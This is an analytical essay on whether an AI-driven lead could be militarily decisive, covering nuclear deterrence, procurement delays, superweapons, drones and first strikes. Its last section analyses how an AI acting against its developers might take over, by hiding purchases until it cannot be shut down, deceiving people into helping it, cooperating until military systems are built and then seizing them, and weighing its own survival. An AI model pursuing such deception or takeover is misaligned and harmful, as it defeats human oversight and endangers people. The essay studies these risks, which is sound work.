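In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in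 superintelligence could be just as decisive.

At the pace of MacAskill's "century in a decade", a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But Iraq faced weapons that the coalition had already built and practised with, not designs. If fielding new weapons takes several years, a rival two years behind in invention may have the same designs before the leader gains any advantage on the battlefield.

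Technology may also have had an unusually large effect in the Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's equipment was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly. Better-trained opponents would have lost fewer tanks to the same weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" could give. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country defeat others in most conflicts but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the US Senate a similar warning about "wonder weapons" on behalf of the research organisation RAND. His example is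 a cyberweapon so good at finding flaws that it could disable an enemy's systems in one strike.

Both warnings are about what AI might make possible. Aschenbrenner goes further, saying superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

### When a small actor skips procurement

Slow procurement could give a company or a faction within the government a chance to defeat its own country's military, as Tom Davidson describes in the post *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history and the military takes three years to buy anything, its newest equipment will be behind by about 90 years of progress at the old pace. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its military. Davidson suggests that such a group might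 defeat it with a hundredth of that, or $10 billion, by building the latest weapons without going through official channels.

The gap is 90 years only if the small actor has no delays of its own. Otherwise, it is the difference between the two actors' delays, multiplied by the speed-up in technology. If the small actor needs a year to build its weapons, the gap falls to 60 years. If it needs two years, and technology advances 10 times faster instead of 30, the gap is 10 years.

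An attacker can defeat particular targets while spending a hundredth as much as the defender. Scharre notes that a $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Ukraine drove back one Russian fleet with such boats, but it didn't defeat the rest of Russia's forces with them. A private group would also have to build, test and store its weapons in secret, because the police could raid the factory before the weapons were finished.

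Davidson's argument is therefore more worrying when the people involved already control a government's security services, since they could protect a secret project from inspection. He proposes faster procurement, better monitoring of secret weapons work, or a delay in technological progress until official forces can keep up. Faster procurement, however, could put untrustworthy AI systems in charge of weapons sooner.

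### More of the weapons that already exist

An industrial lead could be useful even without new kinds of weapons. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, but early in Binder's slower transition it would mean only about 1.4 times.

Existing weapons reduce the advantage further at first. Suppose two countries each start with weapons equal to ten years of production, and neither scraps any. The leader's output begins to double every year, while the rival's stays flat for two years and then starts doubling every year too.

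| Time since the leader began | Leader's yearly output compared with rival's | Leader's total weapons compared with rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 years | 4 times | 3.9 times |

A large enough numerical advantage can be overwhelming in a conventional war. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of this during the First World War. If every weapon on each side can fire at any weapon on the other, a force four times as large destroys an opponent with equally good weapons while losing about 3 per cent of its own. If the weapons fight one-to-one duels instead, the larger force still wins but loses 25 per cent. Real battles fit neither version well, because terrain, skill and surprise also matter.

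An industrial and military lead is less useful against an opponent with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States hasn't persuaded it to give them up, despite having more bombs, tanks and money.

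Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. In a crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment makes the same point about Russia in an interview with Rodriguez. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters it considers vital.

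Four times the output would therefore give the leader a much smaller advantage against a nuclear power than against anyone else. It could still help the leader win a war over territory that its opponent didn't consider worth a nuclear risk. It could also be decisive against most of the world's governments, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and some of the others have no ally that would use them on their behalf.

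The best argument that an industrial lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent rests on mass-produced missile defence. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of success and defenders fire four at each of 1,000 warheads, one or two warheads get through on average. If the attacker adds nine convincing decoys for every warhead, the defenders need 40,000 interceptors instead of 4,000. A fault in shared software could also make every interceptor miss. A fourfold industrial lead wouldn't guarantee safety, though a thousandfold lead might make the contest very different.

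### New kinds of weapon

Proposals for AI-designed superweapons differ greatly in how much new science and industry they need. pimpale suggests judging each by its technological readiness, the materials it requires and how long somebody would have to control a superintelligence to make it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Proposal | New science | Materials and factories | What testing could show |
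|---|---|---|---|
| Much better cyberattacks | Little | Mostly existing computers | Success on copies, not on the enemy's real network |
| AI analysis of existing intelligence | Little | Mostly existing computers | Accuracy on known cases, not against new deceptions |
| Large swarms of cooperating drones | Some | Many factories | Performance in exercises |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Some | A vast production programme | Single interceptions, not a full attack |
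| Sensors that reveal all submarines | Possibly a lot | Equipment across whole oceans | Detection of one's own submarines |
| Weapons made by molecular machines | Fundamental advances | A new kind of manufacturing | Very little until the machines exist |

pimpale expects the first dangerous weapons from AI to be ones that people have already imagined, since these should be easiest to develop. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built one. This is a sensible place to start, but a list of known ideas can't show how likely an unexpected one is.

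The proposals at the top of the table could be carried out soonest and with the least warning. Winter-Levy notes that a country could greatly improve its analysis of satellite images without its rivals realising. They would be much more likely to notice if it started filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences. An industrial lead is therefore easier to see and respond to than a lead in software.

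Cyberattack is the most plausible early wonder weapon, because AGI could do most of the work itself. The political scientist Alex Weisiger is sceptical. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he observes that Russia had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine and still didn't disable the country. He adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into computers disconnected from outside networks.

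Disconnecting a system from the internet doesn't fully protect it from cyberattacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that wasn't connected. But Stuxnet took years to prepare and caused temporary damage at one plant. Fearon argues that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would also have temporary effects, so an attacker would need to follow up quickly with physical force.

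### First strikes that nobody can rehearse

A country is safe from a nuclear first strike if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, lists three ways to defeat this *second-strike capability*. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or intercept them after launch.

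Destroying every target at once is hard because a small failure rate on each one adds up. Suppose a country has 110 nuclear submarines and mobile launchers in hiding, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 only 33 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent each, the attacker still fails about one time in ten. Winter-Levy thinks one surviving submarine would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

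AI would help with the search, particularly on land, where it could quickly sort through satellite images that human analysts have no time to study. Searching the ocean is harder because seawater blocks radar, sound behaves unpredictably in it, and modern submarines are so quiet that two have collided without detecting each other. Defenders also have cheap ways to respond, including decoys, netting over roads and more frequent movement, many of which need no advanced AI.

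An attacker could test individual sensors and missiles but not the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for thousands of steps that nobody had ever performed together. A Soviet system from the 1980s, which Scharre recalls in his own interview with Rodriguez, shows how such predictions can go wrong. It was meant to warn of a surprise American attack, but Soviet intelligence rewarded its officers for sending in reports, so they sent worthless ones. The system also had no real attack to learn from.

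These arguments make a deliberate first strike unlikely, but they don't rule out one by a leader who is desperate or misinformed. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Most would probably hesitate, but one who expected to be attacked within hours might not.

### Limits to cleverness and speed in battle

Superior intelligence is less useful against an opponent who acts unpredictably. If a general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack in the north or the south, even the best possible mind can guess the direction correctly only half the time until it sees troops moving. Weisiger also points out that great strategic successes have often been gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes, but the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have come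 up with the same plan, but it couldn't have removed that risk.

Drones under AI control would have an advantage because they could react and coordinate much faster than people can. But Weisiger expects an army that relied on them to lose equipment quickly and depend on constant resupply. Recent experience supports this. Scharre reports that the United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran in early 2026 and will need years to replace them. The side with faster factories could therefore keep fighting at full speed for longer.

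Rivals also copy and adapt. Scharre writes that Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies use the American models to train their own. He cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were, on average, less than three years apart in technology. Success depended more on how well each side used its weapons than on how advanced they were. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval planes.

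A lead of months could matter much more if AI sped up progress. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, which is more than Biddle's average. But rivals could also copy a new weapon faster if their AI systems could work out how it functioned, so the historical average is uncertain evidence either way.

Cheap drones have so far helped weaker countries. During 39 days of fighting, the United States struck Iran more than 13,000 times, while Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Scharre concludes that the United States didn't achieve its aims despite being far more powerful by every measure. An American Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so a defender who shoots down a Shahed with a Patriot spends more than 100 times what the drone cost.

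This advantage for the weaker side may not last. The United States now has an interceptor that costs about $15,000, less than half as much as the drone. If AGI and robots made all such weapons cheap, the country with the largest automated industry could build the most drones and the most interceptors. Its problem would be getting its military to adopt them. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying only 50,000, although the Pentagon plans far more by 2028.

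Drones also seem to help defenders, at least in Ukraine. Scharre told Rodriguez that troops there can't gather for an assault without being seen from above, which helps keep the front lines static. Fearon expects AGI to strengthen this effect, because attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay hidden. That would make conquest harder even for a country with a large lead, though an army could send swarms of expendable drones or robots across ground that soldiers couldn't cross.

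### If change outruns the response

Most of the sceptical arguments assume that threatened countries have time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that they might not. If AI improves a country's weapons faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals' nuclear forces could be vulnerable for a time. The length of that period would depend on the response needed, since an army can put up netting within weeks but a navy needs years to build a submarine.

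The country with the lead would face delays too. It would have to test the new system, retrain its forces and persuade its leaders to rely on it, all without alarming its rivals. For a physical system such as missile defence, its delays would probably be at least as long as its rivals'. A breakthrough in software is more dangerous because the leading country could use it almost at once.

Aschenbrenner could also reply that sceptics underestimate what a much greater intelligence would invent. Fearon compares such unlimited speculation to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AI can do anything that physics allows, including controlling enemy leaders' minds, then no defence will work and planning is pointless. He is right that this can't guide policy, but some unforeseen weapons may still be possible, since most generals in 1930 would have seen the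 atomic bomb as the same kind of speculation.

The size of the lead matters most. A country with four times its rival's output, or a few months' lead in AI, looks unlikely to defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. If one country kept its lead for a decade and became a thousand times more productive than its rivals, arguments based on today's costs of attack and defence would be much less reliable. Fearon would answer that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles, so even an enormous missile shield might not be enough.

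False beliefs about an advantage could be dangerous too. Another contributor to the same volume, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. During the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to consider sabotaging a rival's AI projects for similar reasons, and think this threat could deter anyone from seeking a monopoly. The threat could also start a war if a government misjudged how close its rival was to a monopoly.

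### An AI acting without a state

Unlike a government with a lead, an AI that turned against its developers would start with no territory, factories or legal authority. But many of the things that restrain governments wouldn't restrain it.

| Limit | Government with a lead | AI acting against its developers |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Owns them or can take them over | Has to gain access to other people's |
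| Materials | Can buy openly or requisition | Has to avoid suspicion |
| Time | Until rivals respond | Until people notice and stop it |
| Human help | Can pay people or give orders | Has to deceive, pay or persuade people |
| Testing | Has ranges and exercises | Has simulations and hidden trials |
| Procurement rules and politics | Often cause long delays | Have little direct effect |
| Nuclear retaliation | A very strong deterrent | Perhaps a weak deterrent |

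The need for secrecy would be the tightest limit on such an AI. It would have to hide each order, payment and delivery for as long as people could still shut it down, whereas a government can spend three years building a weapon in a guarded factory. Building an army from nothing this way looks very difficult. Cyberattack would be much easier because it needs computers instead of factories, but it wouldn't by itself give the AI lasting control of anything physical.

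A more plausible route is for the AI to take over machines that people have already built. Governments might put AI in charge of robot factories, drones and military planning to keep up with rivals. The AI could cooperate until those systems were finished, by which time people would have solved its problems with materials, testing and procurement. The Modern War Institute article recommends connecting every American military platform to data centres by satellite so that AGI can learn from the battlefield. This would make the forces more effective, but it could also give a hostile AI access to all of them.

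Nuclear deterrence might not work against such an AI, because it has no cities to protect, though it would still need power stations, chips and data centres, which a nuclear war could destroy. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his case against states gaining a decisive advantage doesn't settle whether such an AI could gain one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which people playing senior US officials had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show whether an AI could obtain the equipment to win.

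Biological weapons are the main exception to the need for large factories, because some infectious agents spread by themselves. Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals or small groups cause this kind of harm than about it helping one great power conquer another. He notes that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen, and that making and delivering biological agents has been a serious obstacle for such groups.

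An AI that wanted to survive would have another reason to avoid mass killing: it would need people to repair power stations and make chips until robots could do all of this work, probably years after AGI arrived. That would not restrain an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or a person using an AI to cause as much harm as possible.
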